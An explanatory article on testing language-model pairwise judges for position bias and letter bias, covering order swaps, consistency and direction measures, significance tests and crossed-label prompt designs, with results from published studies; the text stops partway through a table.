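# Testing language-model pairwise judges for position bias and letter bias

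## What can drive a pairwise judge's verdict

A pairwise judge is a language model that reads a question and two answers, then names the better answer. Researchers and companies use such judges mostly where no simple program can mark an answer, as with essays, advice or summaries. People can also compare the answers, but they are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model could replace human judges. When ties were excluded, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of votes, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%.

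Much of judges' work is ranking models. Zheng and colleagues had judges compare six models' answers to 80 questions, then ranked the models by the share of comparisons each one won. Verdicts also serve as training data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer trains a model to give the kind of answer that wins comparisons, and a judge can make those comparisons in place of people. *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2* (Lail, 2026) lists RLHF, benchmarking and the testing of finished applications as current uses of judges. After changing a prompt or a training method, a researcher may also ask a judge whether the new answers beat the old ones, and report the win rate as the result of the experiment.

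A fault in the judge can move a model up a ranking or teach a model in training to imitate the wrong answers. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore treats the judge's sensitivity to answer order as a problem of reward design. It describes a training method that rewards the judge for reaching correct verdicts and for giving the same verdict in both orders.

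### The prompt and the reply

A minimal prompt for a pairwise judge looks like this:

```
Question: Why does ice float on water?

Answer A: Water expands when it freezes, so ice is less dense
than liquid water.

Answer B: Ice is colder than water, and cold things rise.

Which answer is better? Reply with one letter, A or B.
```

Each answer appears in a slot, first or second in the prompt, and has a label, here the letter A or B. The judge replies with the label of the answer it chooses.

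Prompts in real use are longer. Zheng and colleagues wrote one that lists qualities to consider, such as accuracy and depth, requires a short explanation before the verdict, and allows a third letter, C, for a tie. It also includes an instruction to avoid position biases and not to favour certain names. Despite this instruction, all three judges in their test leaned strongly towards one slot.

There are two ways to read the verdict. In the first, the judge must reply at once with a letter, and the researcher looks at the probabilities behind the reply. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token it might write. Suppose it gives "A" a probability of 0.54 and "B" 0.36, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens. The researcher drops the remainder and rescales:

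P(A) = 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.60

The strength of a judge's verdict is useful information because it can change when the letter doesn't. For example, a change in the prompt might lower P(A) from 0.90 to 0.60, which leaves the verdict at A but makes it weaker. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) separately counts the prompts on which the verdict stays the same but its probability moves by more than 0.10.

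In the second way, the judge writes out a comparison that ends with a letter, and a program extracts the letter. This suits judges that reason before they reply, and services that do not reveal token probabilities. It yields only the letter, unless the researcher sends the prompt many times and counts how often each letter appears. Some replies also break the required format. For the three judges that Zheng and colleagues tested, between 0% and 3.8% of replies did.

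A judge's written comparison is weaker evidence of why it chose an answer than it seems. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan, one from GPT-3.5 and one from Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model. GPT-4 preferred whichever answer came first and called it more detailed. Both explanations mentioned only the content of the answers, which was the same in both orders.

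### Four drivers behind one letter

Suppose the judge replies "A" to the question about ice. Answer A is correct, so the judge may have chosen it for its content. The judge may also have a position bias, a tendency to prefer the answer in a particular position, and answer A comes first. It may have a letter bias, a tendency to prefer whichever answer has the letter A. Or the reply may be due to chance, and the same prompt could produce "B" on another run.

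Chance can affect the verdict because most systems pick each token at random, in proportion to its probability, and one early word in a written comparison can lead to a different verdict. Small numerical differences in the computation can have the same effect, and *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) notes that long reasoning gives them more steps in which to grow. The paper measured how often judges changed their verdicts on identical input, and found that stability varied roughly 40-fold between judges.

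Repeating a comparison reduces the effect of chance on the verdict but requires more calls to the judge. Google Cloud's evaluation service lets a user call the judge up to 32 times per item, and its documentation, *Configure a judge model*, recommends four. Repetition does not remove a bias towards a slot or a letter, because every repeat has the same bias. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues therefore measure stability under repetition separately from stability under a change of order.

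A single verdict of "A" fits all four explanations equally well. Collecting more verdicts in the same format helps only in part, because the usual format ties the letter to the slot. Zheng and colleagues' prompt always labels the first answer A and the second B, as does Google Cloud's template, which puts "Response A" above "Response B". Swapping the answers leaves the letters in place, so a judge that favours the first slot and a judge that favours the letter A will give identical replies to every prompt of this kind. Telling them apart requires a prompt that moves the letters independently of the slots.

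The literature often doesn't distinguish position bias from letter bias. Shi and colleagues define position bias by an answer's place in the prompt. KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, describes it as a preference for responses in "slot A", which refers to both the place and the letter. For many purposes the distinction doesn't matter, since either bias distorts a win rate in the same way. It does matter for removing the bias, because new labels remove a letter bias but leave a position bias unchanged.

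### Counting the letter A

The easiest way to check a judge is to count how often it replies "A". This needs no extra calls and no knowledge of which answers are good, but it does require choosing at random, for each pair, which answer goes first.

If the two answers are placed in random order, a judge with no position or letter bias picks "A" about half of the time, even if one model wins 95% of the comparisons. This is because the answer it prefers is in the first slot half of the time. A share of "A" verdicts far from one half therefore shows that the judge has a position or letter bias.

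A rough model shows how much the share can tell. Suppose the judge follows the content on a fraction c of the prompts and replies at random on a fraction r. On a fraction h_A it says "A" whatever the answers are, and on a fraction h_B it says "B" in the same way. The four fractions add up to one. Then:

share of A = c/2 + r/2 + h_A = 1/2 + (h_A − h_B)/2

If, on 1,000 prompts, a judge follows the content on 500, replies at random on 200, replies "A" regardless on 250 and "B" regardless on 50, the expected number of A's is 250 + 100 + 250 = 600, or 60%. If it instead ignored content and replied at random on all 700 prompts where habit does not decide, the expected number would still be 350 + 250 = 600. The expected share of A's does not depend on how those 700 prompts are split between content and chance, so a share of one half does not show that the judge reads the answers. Purely random replies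 would give the same share. So would two opposite habits of equal size, such as favouring the first slot on short answers and the second on long ones.

(Real judges are less tidy than this. A leaning and a difference in quality probably act together on the same pair, so that the habit decides the close cases and the content decides the clear ones. The conclusion about one half does not depend on that detail.)

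The table gives the expected results for four judges, each driven by a single factor. In the last column, placement is not random, and the answer with the better content comes first in 70% of the prompts.

| What the judge follows | Reply to the ice prompt | Share of A, random placement | Share of A, better answer first in 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | A | 50% | 70% |
| The first slot | A | 100% | 100% |
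| The letter A | A | 100% | 100% |
| Chance | A or B | 50% | 50% |

With n independent verdicts, the share of A's from a judge with no position or letter bias varies around 50% with a standard error of 0.5/√n. For 100 verdicts the standard error is 5 percentage points, so 55 A's are little evidence of bias. For 400 verdicts it is 2.5 points, so 240 A's (60%) are four standard errors above half, which chance would almost never produce. If the prompt allows ties, the count should include only the A and B verdicts.

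Judging every pair in both orders gives exactly the balance that random placement approximates, since each answer appears first once. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) did this with a panel of four open models, and the panel chose "A" 77.8% of the time. By the formula above, a judge would produce that rate if it said "A" regardless of the answers on about 56% of the prompts and had no habit on the rest. The four models differed. For Google's Gemma, the paper estimates that about 88% of choices in a single order follow the first position.

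Without random placement the count means little, as the 70% in the first row of the table suggests. The count can also look balanced when the judge has a habit of saying "A". Suppose a new model always stands second and has the better answer in 60% of the pairs, while the judge says "A" regardless of content on 20% of them and follows the content on the rest. The share of A is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 52%, which looks balanced, but the new model's win rate is only 48%, so it loses despite having the better answer more often. *Pinned and Still Unstable* acknowledges a risk of this kind in its main comparisons, where the reference answer always came first, so a position preference would not average out and could shift the win rates.

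In *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz (2026) had four language models compare dictionary definitions in 8,000 blind pairings. "Definition A" won 65.7% of the time, which they call a position bias. If the definitions were placed at random, the result shows that the judges favoured A, whether for its position or its letter. The excess over 50% is about 28 standard errors, far too large for chance even if the 8,000 verdicts are not fully independent. If placement was not random, the result needs more careful interpretation, because the same judges favoured their own definitions by up to 73.3 percentage points. That preference alone would have raised A's share if the models' definitions had come first more often than the dictionaries'.

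Some evaluation software now varies the order of the answers automatically. Arize, a company that makes tools for monitoring AI applications, describes an evaluator that shuffles the order for each example, calls the answers "Candidate 1" and "Candidate 2", and translates the choice back afterwards. Google Cloud offers a setting that reverses the two answers on half of the calls. Both methods remove a constant bias from the average, but to measure that bias, someone must also count how often the judge picks each position.

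Advice on auditing judges has been slower to include a test of order. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports on October 2026 guidance from Google that lists position bias among the known faults of judges. It recommends auditing a judge by scoring the same output several times, comparing the judge with human experts using measures that correct for chance agreement, and using several judges together. None of these steps swaps the order of the answers, and repeated scoring would miss position bias completely, because a judge that always replies "A" gives the same verdict every time.

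### Following the content and being right

A judge with no position or letter bias can still be wrong. A verdict follows the content if something in the answers decides it. It is right if the answer it names is better by a standard outside the judge, such as a known solution or the vote of experts. A verdict can have either property without the other. For example, a judge that always says "A" ignores the content but is right on half of all pairs when the answers are placed at random.

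In an example from Zheng and colleagues, the answers being compared led GPT-4 into an arithmetic error. The question asked for the total price of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which is $280. One answer gave $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 correctly calculated the parts as $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and declared the second answer correct. Asked the question on its own, it answered $280. On ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 verdicts. When the researchers had it solve each problem separately first and included its solution in the judging prompt, the number fell to 3. Models have become far better at arithmetic since 2023, but a judge reads the answers before giving its verdict, so a wrong answer can still mislead it.

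*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) found the same gap on a larger scale. It had four judges compare pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark that supplies a reference verdict for each pair. When a judge picked the same answer in both orders, it agreed with the reference only 60–69% of the time. Some of the wrong verdicts may be due to chance rather than errors about content, since a judge choosing at random would also pick the same answer twice on half of the pairs. But chance is unlikely to explain most of them unless the judges were close to guessing.

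When a judge bases its verdict on the text of the answers but for a bad reason, that reason is most likely length or style. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found no position bias in any of five language-model judges from 2026, but a bias towards longer answers in all five. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured a style bias of 0.76 to 0.92 in five judge models, against a position bias of at most 0.04. Judges like these would easily pass the letter count. They would also still prefer a padded or attractively formatted answer after any swap of slots and letters, because the padding and formatting move with the answer.

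## Swapping the order of the two answers

Counting how often a judge answers A can show that it leans towards a slot or a letter, but not which verdicts that bias changed. To find those verdicts, a researcher has the judge compare the same two answers twice, once in each order. This order swap doubles the number of calls but doesn't require knowing which answer is better.

### The procedure

The researcher first sends the prompt with answer X in the first slot, labelled A, and answer Y in the second slot, labelled B. The researcher then swaps the answers and sends the prompt again, keeping the question, instructions, model and settings the same. The labels stay with the slots, so Y is now labelled A.

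Next, a program translates each letter back into an answer. In the prompt about ice, "A" means the answer about density in the original order and the answer about cold things rising after the swap, so a judge that prefers the same answer both times must change its letter. An easy mistake is to compare the letters instead of the answers, which would make a judge that always replies "A" look perfectly consistent.

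Each pair then has one of these outcomes:

| Reply with X first | Reply with Y first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | X wins in both orders |
| B | A | Y wins in both orders |
| A | A | First-slot flip: the judge picks the first slot twice |
| B | B | Second-slot flip: the judge picks the second slot twice |
| Tie | Tie | Consistent tie |
| Tie in one order, A or B in the other | | One-sided tie |
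| Invalid reply in either order | | No result |

Researchers treat one-sided ties differently. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, a verdict of A should become B after the swap, B should become A, and a tie should stay a tie. Any other outcome is an error, so a tie that turns into a win counts as much as a full switch from one answer to the other. By this rule, its eight judges made errors on 31.4% of verdicts on average, and the best of them on 24.4%. Shi and colleagues also count a one-sided tie as inconsistent, and assign it to the slot the judge picked in the order that didn't produce a tie. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, a benchmark of 2,205 answer pairs in seven languages, give a one-sided tie half the weight of a full switch when they measure which slot a judge favors.

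Consistency figures usually exclude pairs with an invalid reply, which can matter a lot for weak judges. In PRIMEAPE, the small model Qwen2.5-7B gave a valid verdict in both orders for only 60.4% of its decisions, so its consistency figure covers only the comparisons where it followed the format both times.

### Early results

The swap became a standard check on judges in 2023. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, used it on answers by Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT to 80 questions. Their judges scored each answer from 1 to 10 instead of replying with a letter, and the higher score won. The prompt told the judges not to let the order affect them. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna-13B won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second. GPT-4 favored the first answer instead, and Vicuna-13B won 51.3% of the comparisons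 when it came first and 23.8% when it came second.

Wang and colleagues summarised such results in a conflict rate:

conflict rate = pairs whose result changes after the swap / all pairs

The conflict rate, the share of pairs whose result changed when the answers were swapped, was 66 of 80 for ChatGPT and 37 of 80 for GPT-4. This rate doesn't show which slot the judge favoured, but the win rates sometimes can. When ChatGPT compared Vicuna-13B with a weaker model, Alpaca-13B, 42 results changed. Vicuna-13B won 30 comparisons from the first slot and 72 from the second. The difference is also 42, so every change must have favoured the second slot.

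In the same year, Zheng and colleagues recorded the direction directly. They had GPT-3.5 answer each of their 80 questions twice, which gave pairs of very similar answers, and showed each pair to three judges in both orders. Converted from percentages into numbers of pairs, the results were:

| Judge | Consistent | Favoured the first slot | Favoured the second slot | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
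| Claude-v1 | 19 | 60 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 37 | 40 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-4 | 52 | 24 | 4 | 0 |

All three judges, including GPT-3.5, favoured the answer shown first. But Wang and colleagues had found that ChatGPT, which ran on a version of GPT-3.5, favoured the one shown second. The two studies used different prompts and reply formats, so a position bias measured with one prompt may not carry over to another.

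Zheng and colleagues also tried adding three examples of good judgments to GPT-4's prompt, which raised its consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%. They did not make the longer prompt their default, partly because a more consistent judge is not necessarily more accurate, and partly because it made each call four times as expensive.

### Consistency and direction

Suppose a judge gives a valid verdict without ties on n pairs, in both orders. It keeps its winner on k of them, and there are f first-slot flips and s second-slot flips. Three measures describe the result:

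consistency = k / n

first-slot share = (k + 2f) / 2n

net order effect = (f − s) / n

The first-slot share is the proportion of all 2n verdicts that went to the first slot. A pair that keeps its winner after the swap adds one first-slot verdict, because the winner is in the first slot in one of the two orders. A first-slot flip adds two, and a second-slot flip adds none.

Suppose a judge sees 200 pairs in both orders and keeps its winner on 120 of them, with X winning 80 of those. The other 80 pairs are 60 first-slot flips, where the judge picks the first answer both times, and 20 second-slot flips. Consistency is 120/200 = 60%. Each consistent pair contributes one first-slot pick and each first-slot flip contributes two, so the first-slot share is (120 + 120)/400, which is coincidentally also 60%. The net order effect is (60 − 20)/200 = 0.20. This effect is always twice the amount by which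 the first-slot share exceeds one half.

The net order effect is also the difference between X's win rate when it comes first and its win rate when it comes second. If X always came first, it would win the 80 pairs it wins in both orders plus the 60 first-slot flips, or 140 of 200 (70%). If X always came second, it would win the same 80 plus the 20 second-slot flips, or 100 of 200 (50%). A researcher who used only one order could therefore report either a clear win for X or a draw, with the same judge and the same answers.

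If the 80 flips instead split evenly, with 40 to each slot, consistency is still 60%, but the net order effect is zero, and X wins 60% in either order. We can't distinguish this judge from the one with the 60/20 split by consistency alone.

Two of the twelve judges in PRIMEAPE form almost such a pair. They judged each pair of answers on five criteria, such as relevance and truthfulness, and could declare ties. (All values are percentages except the position score, which is the net order effect with one-sided ties at half weight.)

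| Judge | Same verdict | First-slot flips | Second-slot flips | Position score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 70.9 | 14.5 | 1.5 | +0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.1 | 4.9 | 5.7 | −0.01 |
| Average of twelve judges | 64.8 | 15.0 | 4.2 | +0.14 |

The first two judges keep their verdicts about equally often, but only LLaMA-3.3-70B leans towards one slot. Qwen3-32B has few full flips in either direction. Most of its changes are one-sided ties, which make up about 21% of its decisions (calculated by subtraction). On average across the twelve judges, about 16% of decisions are one-sided ties, so counting only full flips would miss almost half of all changes.

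The average leaning also depends on the question put to the judge. Mikhailov and colleagues measured a position score of +0.20 for relevance but only +0.06 for naturalness. The score also varied by language, from +0.20 to +0.21 in English, Norwegian and Spanish to between +0.07 and +0.09 in Hindi, Yoruba and French. The language subsets differ in tasks and in the models that wrote the answers, so language may not be the cause.

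A judge's win rates in the two orders can also separate the effect of order from that of content. Let p1 be X's win rate when it comes first and p2 its win rate when it comes second. Then:

content part = (p1 + p2)/2 − 1/2

order part = (p1 − p2)/2

In the 200-pair example, p1 is 0.70 and p2 is 0.50, so both parts are 0.10. X wins 50 + 10 + 10 = 70% in the first slot and 50 + 10 − 10 = 50% in the second.

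Ogata, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *MEDit-Bench*, applied this split to a judge that compares edited videos. Professional editors and an AI model had cut the same footage to convey a given message, and a Gemini model picked the better edit. It chose the human edit 55.6% of the time when that edit came first and 20.2% when it came second. Content counts equally in both orders, so the whole difference of 35.4 percentage points is due to order, and the order part is half of that, or 17.7 points. The average win rate of the human edits is 37.9%, so the content part is 50 − 37.9 = 12.1 points in favour of the AI, which is smaller than the order part.

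The part of a judge's preference that comes from the content of the answers may differ from people's preferences. In a study by Ogata and colleagues, human evaluators preferred the human edit to the AI edit in 56.7% of cases, but the language-model judge preferred the AI edits even after the researchers balanced the order.

### Shi and colleagues' three measures

Shi and colleagues tested 15 judges with three measures that later studies often use or adapt. One of these, position consistency, is the share of valid pairs on which the judge prefers the same answer in both orders or calls a tie both times. It is 60% in the 200-pair example.

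Preference fairness measures the direction. It runs from −1, when every pair is a first-slot flip, to +1, when every pair is a second-slot flip. Shi and colleagues designed it to combine two older measures. One divides the number of flips in each direction by the number of all pairs. The other divides it by the number of inconsistent pairs only. Their formula multiplies each count by its share of the inconsistent pairs:

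raw score = s × s/(f + s) − f × f/(f + s)

The raw score is then rescaled to between −1 and +1. In the example, the raw score is 20 × 0.25 − 60 × 0.75 = −40, and dividing by 200 gives −0.20. This is the net order effect with its sign reversed. The two always match in this way because the formula's numerator, s² − f², equals (s − f)(s + f), and the factor s + f cancels, leaving s − f. Preference fairness therefore carries the same information as the net order effect.

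They are right, however, to object to dividing by the inconsistent pairs alone. A judge with only two flips in 1,000 pairs would look extremely biased if both went to the same slot. *BayesJudge* (2026) shows why the number of flips should be reported along with their split. On a collection of machine-written summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 794 second-slot flips and one first-slot flip, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced 68 and 38. The second slot received 99.9% of Claude Haiku 4.5's flips and 64% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's, but Claude Haiku 4.5 also had 7.5 times as many flips. Both judges leaned towards the second slot, unlike those tested by Zheng and colleagues.

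The third measure, repetition stability, shows how much a judge's verdicts vary by chance. The researcher sends the identical prompt several times, finds the share of replies that gave the most frequent verdict, and averages this share over all prompts. A value of 1 means that the judge always gave the same verdict when a prompt was repeated. Shi and colleagues sent each prompt three times. With two possible verdicts, at least two of the three replies must agree, so stability cannot fall below 2/3. A judge that chose at random would give three matching replies a quarter of the time and two matching replies otherwise, so its expected stability is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.75. A stability of 0.80 in this design is therefore close to what guessing would produce.

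### Flips that chance produces

A flip does not prove that the order mattered. Suppose a judge picks X with probability p whichever slot it stands in, and its two calls are independent. It flips if it picks X and then Y, or Y and then X:

flip rate = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This judge has no position or letter bias, but it flips on 18% of pairs if p is 0.9, on 42% if p is 0.7 and on 50% if p is 0.5.

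The judge with the 40/40 split could be of this kind. Suppose it always picks X on 40 of the 200 pairs and picks at random each time on the other 160. On average, it picks the same answer in both orders on 80 of those 160, with 40 wins each for X and Y. The other 80 are flips, 40 first-slot and 40 second-slot. Adding the 40 pairs where it always picks X brings X's wins to 80, which matches the counts in the example.

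With an order effect, X has a probability p1 of winning in the first slot and p2 in the second. For independent calls:

probability of a first-slot flip = p1(1 − p2)

probability of a second-slot flip = (1 − p1)p2

difference = p1 − p2

If p1 is 0.7 and p2 is 0.5, the probabilities are 0.35 and 0.15, and their difference is 0.20. Chance produces flips in both directions equally, so it cancels out in the net order effect, but every additional flip lowers the consistency rate. A low consistency rate can therefore mean a strong order effect, a noisy judge or both.

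To tell these apart, the researcher needs a repeat baseline, which is how often the verdict changes when the judge gets the identical prompt again. A judge without an order effect should change its verdict as often after a repeat as after a swap. PRIMEAPE collected only one reply per prompt, so it has no such baseline, and some of the changes in its results may be due to chance. Chance alone would not produce the imbalance between 15.0% and 4.2% across so many comparisons.

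In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured both kinds of change. They sent the same prompts three to five times in each order, with the randomness setting at zero. They also turned off response caching, which can return a stored reply instead of running the judge again. Two of their judges had almost the same flip rate on Zheng and colleagues' questions, but for different reasons.

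Qwen 3 8B flipped on 18.9% of the pairs. When it judged the same prompt repeatedly, 99.5% of its verdicts matched the most frequent one, so two runs disagreed on only about 1% of prompts. Nearly all its flips must therefore come from the order of the answers. Minimax M2.7 flipped on 18.1%, but only 94.3% of its repeated verdicts matched the most frequent one. Two of its runs disagreed on about 11% of prompts, so chance could account for more than half of its flip rate.

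Norman and colleagues stress that a biased judge can look good if it is tested only by repeating the same comparison. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat reliability of the judges they tested this way, at 0.992, where 1 is perfect agreement. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.988 but still flipped its verdict on 12.2% of pairs when the answers were swapped.

Their separate figures for position bias need more caution. They define position bias as the distance between one half and A's share of wins, and report 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Flips on 18.9% of pairs can move the first-slot share by at most 0.095, about half the reported figure. The two figures come from separate runs, and ties may have lowered A's share of wins even if the judge favored neither position. The flip rate and the repeat baseline are therefore better evidence of the order effect than the bias score.

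The video judge in MEDit-Bench was less stable. Three runs in the same order agreed on 83% to 87% of pairs, so 13% to 17% of its verdicts changed by chance. But swapping the order moved the win rate by 35.4 points, which requires the judge to have picked whichever answer came first, in both orders, on at least 35.4% of pairs. That is more than twice the rate of change between repeated runs.

### The excess over the repeat baseline

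Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, turn this comparison into a single number, the excess:

excess = consistency on repetition − consistency after the change

The "change" can be any alteration that should not affect the verdict. For position bias, it is the swap. If a judge keeps 95% of its verdicts on repetition and 60% after the swap, the excess is 0.35, meaning the swap changes 35 more verdicts per 100 pairs than repetition does. To measure the excess, Lukassen and colleagues sent each of 439 pairs to the judge three times, twice in the original order and once swapped.

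The correction changed their results considerably. Part of their study compared language-model judges with typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text and almost never change a verdict by chance. The typical typed decision model looked more robust than the typical language-model judge of 2026 in eight of eleven bias tests when measured by the raw share of unchanged verdicts, but in only three when measured by the excess.

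The excess counts changes in both directions, while the net order effect subtracts one direction from the other. Opposite biases of equal size therefore cancel out in the net order effect but still appear in the excess.

The excess has a weakness with noisy judges. Suppose that the original order is random and the calls are independent. The swap changes the verdict on a pair with probability p1 + p2 − 2·p1·p2. Repetition changes it with probability 2·p1(1 − p1) or 2·p2(1 − p2), depending on which order came first, and the average of these is p1 + p2 − p1² − p2². Subtracting gives:

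expected excess on a pair = (p1 − p2)²

For a judge without randomness, p1 and p2 are each 0 or 1, so the excess is the share of pairs on which the order decides the verdict. For a noisy judge, the excess can be far smaller than the shift in probability. If X wins with probability 0.7 in the first slot and 0.5 in the second, the order shifts its probability of winning by 0.2, but the expected excess is only 0.04.

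Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that the excess can understate a bias, because a change by chance can undo a change caused by the order. They consider this error small for their judges, which is reasonable because every judge repeated at least 90% of its verdicts on these pairs. The same assumption would be poor for a judge that often picks at random.

### Testing whether the effect is real

A permutation test on the excess checks whether swapping the answers changes more verdicts than repetition does. An exact test on the two kinds of flip checks whether the judge favours one slot.

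The permutation test of Lukassen and colleagues starts from the assumption that the order has no effect. The swapped prompt is then just another repetition, and it should not matter which of the two later verdicts on a pair counts as "repeated" and which as "swapped". For each pair, the computer assigns these roles at random and then recalculates the excess over all pairs. It does this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an excess at least as far from zero as the real one, with the real result counted as one of the shuffles:

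p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as extreme) / 10,001

In the 200-pair example, 80 verdicts change after the swap. Suppose 10 change on repetition, and 5 of these also change after the swap. Then 75 pairs change only after the swap and 5 only on repetition, so the excess is (75 − 5)/200 = 0.35. If the order had no effect, each of these 75 + 5 pairs would be equally likely to be in either group, and the expected split would be 40 to 40. A split of 75 to 5 would practically never occur, so the p-value would be about 0.0001, the lowest that 10,000 shuffles allow.

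The exact version of McNemar's test needs no repetitions. It ignores the pairs that keep their winner, because they contain no information about a leaning. If p1 equals p2, each flip is equally likely to go to the first or the second slot, so the number of first-slot flips behaves like the number of heads in f + s tosses of a fair coin.

With 60 first-slot flips and 20 second-slot flips, the probability that 80 fair coin tosses would give a split at least this uneven in either direction is about 9 in a million. With 6 and 2 flips, the proportions are the same but the probability is 0.29, so the result is weak evidence of bias. The probability is about 0.0002 for GPT-4's split of 24 to 4 in the test by Zheng and colleagues, and about 0.005 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash's split of 38 to 68 in *BayesJudge*.

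A researcher who uses only one of the tests may miss an order effect or misread it, as these three judges on 200 pairs illustrate:

| First-slot flips | Second-slot flips | Changes on repetition | Net order effect | Excess | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | A leaning towards the first slot |
| 40 | 40 | 80 | 0 | 0 | Chance |
| 40 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 0.35 | Leanings in opposite directions on different pairs |

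The exact test detects only the leaning in the top row. The excess also reveals the order effect in the bottom row, but not its direction.

A small p-value also doesn't mean the effect is large. The net order effect of 0.20 in the example has a standard error of about 0.04, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 0.12 to 0.28. Lukassen and colleagues call an effect a bias only if the whole 95% interval of the excess lies above 0.05, that is, if the judge reacts wrongly to more than 5 of 100 prompts beyond chance. The threshold is a judgment call, and they repeated their analysis with 0.02 and 0.10.

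Both tests assume that the pairs are independent, which often isn't true. In PRIMEAPE, five models answered each question, which gave ten pairs of answers. Each answer therefore appears in up to four pairs, and an odd answer could affect all of them. It is then safer to shuffle or resample whole questions instead of single pairs.

### The slot and the letter move together

An ordinary swap exchanges the answers but leaves the letters in place, so all of these measures and tests capture an order effect that mixes position bias with letter bias, and none of them can separate the two.

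Zheng and colleagues ran their swap a second time with different names for the two assistants in the prompt. GPT-4 hardly changed, favouring the first slot on 28.7% of pairs, compared with 30.0% before. Claude-v1 favoured the first slot on 11.2% of pairs, down from 75.0%, and the second slot on 28.7%, up from zero. Much of Claude-v1's apparent preference for the first answer was a preference for the name "Assistant A".

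## Telling a letter habit from a position habit

The test with renamed assistants showed that labels affected Claude-v1's verdicts, but each new name again appeared in only one slot. To measure position bias and letter bias separately, a researcher has to show each answer in each slot under each letter. This crossed design takes four prompts per pair, twice as many as an ordinary swap.

### Four prompts for each pair

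Two of the four prompts are those of the ordinary swap, with A above B. The other two put B above A. For the question about ice, one of them looks like this:

```
Question: Why does ice float on water?

Answer B: Water expands when it freezes, so ice is less dense
than liquid water.

Answer A: Ice is colder than water, and cold things rise.

Which answer is better? Reply with one letter, A or B.
```

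A judge that favours the first slot replies "B" here, while a judge that favours the letter A replies "A". In the usual layout they would give the same reply. The table shows the replies of three judges, each driven by a single factor, to all four prompts:

| Prompt | First slot | Second slot | Prefers the content of X | Favours the first slot | Favours the letter A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X, labelled A | Y, labelled B | A | A | A |
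| 2 | Y, labelled A | X, labelled B | B | A | A |
| 3 | X, labelled B | Y, labelled A | B | B | A |
| 4 | Y, labelled B | X, labelled A | A | B | A |

*CalibraEval* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for correcting biased verdicts, sets out the same four prompts. It calls the step from prompt 1 to prompt 2 a swap of tokens because each answer gets a new letter, but the answers also change slots, so this is the ordinary swap. Only the slots change between prompts 1 and 4, and only the letters change between prompts 1 and 3.

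If the judge returns only a letter, counting verdicts is enough to separate the two biases. Across the four prompts, each letter appears in each slot equally often, so a letter bias can't raise the first slot's share of verdicts and a position bias can't raise A's share. Suppose a judge follows the content on 70 of 100 pairs, always picks the letter A on 20, and always picks the first slot on 10. Of its 400 verdicts, 140 + 40 + 40 = 220 go to the first slot (55%) and 140 + 80 + 20 = 240 go to the letter A (60%). Doubling each share's excess over 50% recovers the 10% position bias and the 20% letter bias. In prompts 1 and 2, the first slot is always labeled A, so using only those prompts gives a single count of 130 out of 200 verdicts (65%). Doubling its excess over 50% gives 30%, the sum of the two biases.

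Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, found three models that an ordinary swap could not have told apart. They gave Llama 2 models questions from Winogrande, a benchmark of sentences with a blank and two candidate words to fill it. They then changed only the letters, only the order, or both, and counted how often the model picked a different word:

| Model | Only the letters change | Only the order changes | Both change (ordinary swap) |
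|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.3% | 96.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 88.7% | 3.8% | 99.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.3% | 20.1% | 100.0% |

The smallest model chose by position, and the two larger ones mostly chose by letter. All three were right on only 44% to 49% of the questions, no better than guessing, so hardly any preference for content interfered with these habits. These are old models answering a question with two short options, a setting where a habit can determine the choice more easily than in a comparison of two full answers.

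### A formula with three terms

Counts miss a bias that is too weak to change the letter. If the judge's probabilities are available, the researcher can measure such a bias by working with log-odds:

log-odds of choosing X = ln(P(X) / P(Y))

A probability of 0.50 gives log-odds of 0, and 0.60 gives ln(0.60/0.40) ≈ 0.41. Log-odds are convenient because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. An increase of 0.8 in log-odds moves a judge from 50% to 69%, but only from 95% to 98%. Measured in probability, the same bias would look large on close pairs and almost absent on clear ones.

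The simplest model of the judge adds up three influences:

log-odds of choosing X = c + s·a + l·b

Here c is the content preference for X, s the position bias and l the letter bias. The value of a is +1 if X is first and −1 if it is second. The value of b is +1 if X is labelled A and −1 if it is labelled B. A positive s is a leaning towards the first slot, and a positive l a leaning towards the letter A. With c = 0.8, s = 0.3 and l = 0.5, the four prompts give:

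| Prompt | a | b | Sum | Log-odds | P(X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
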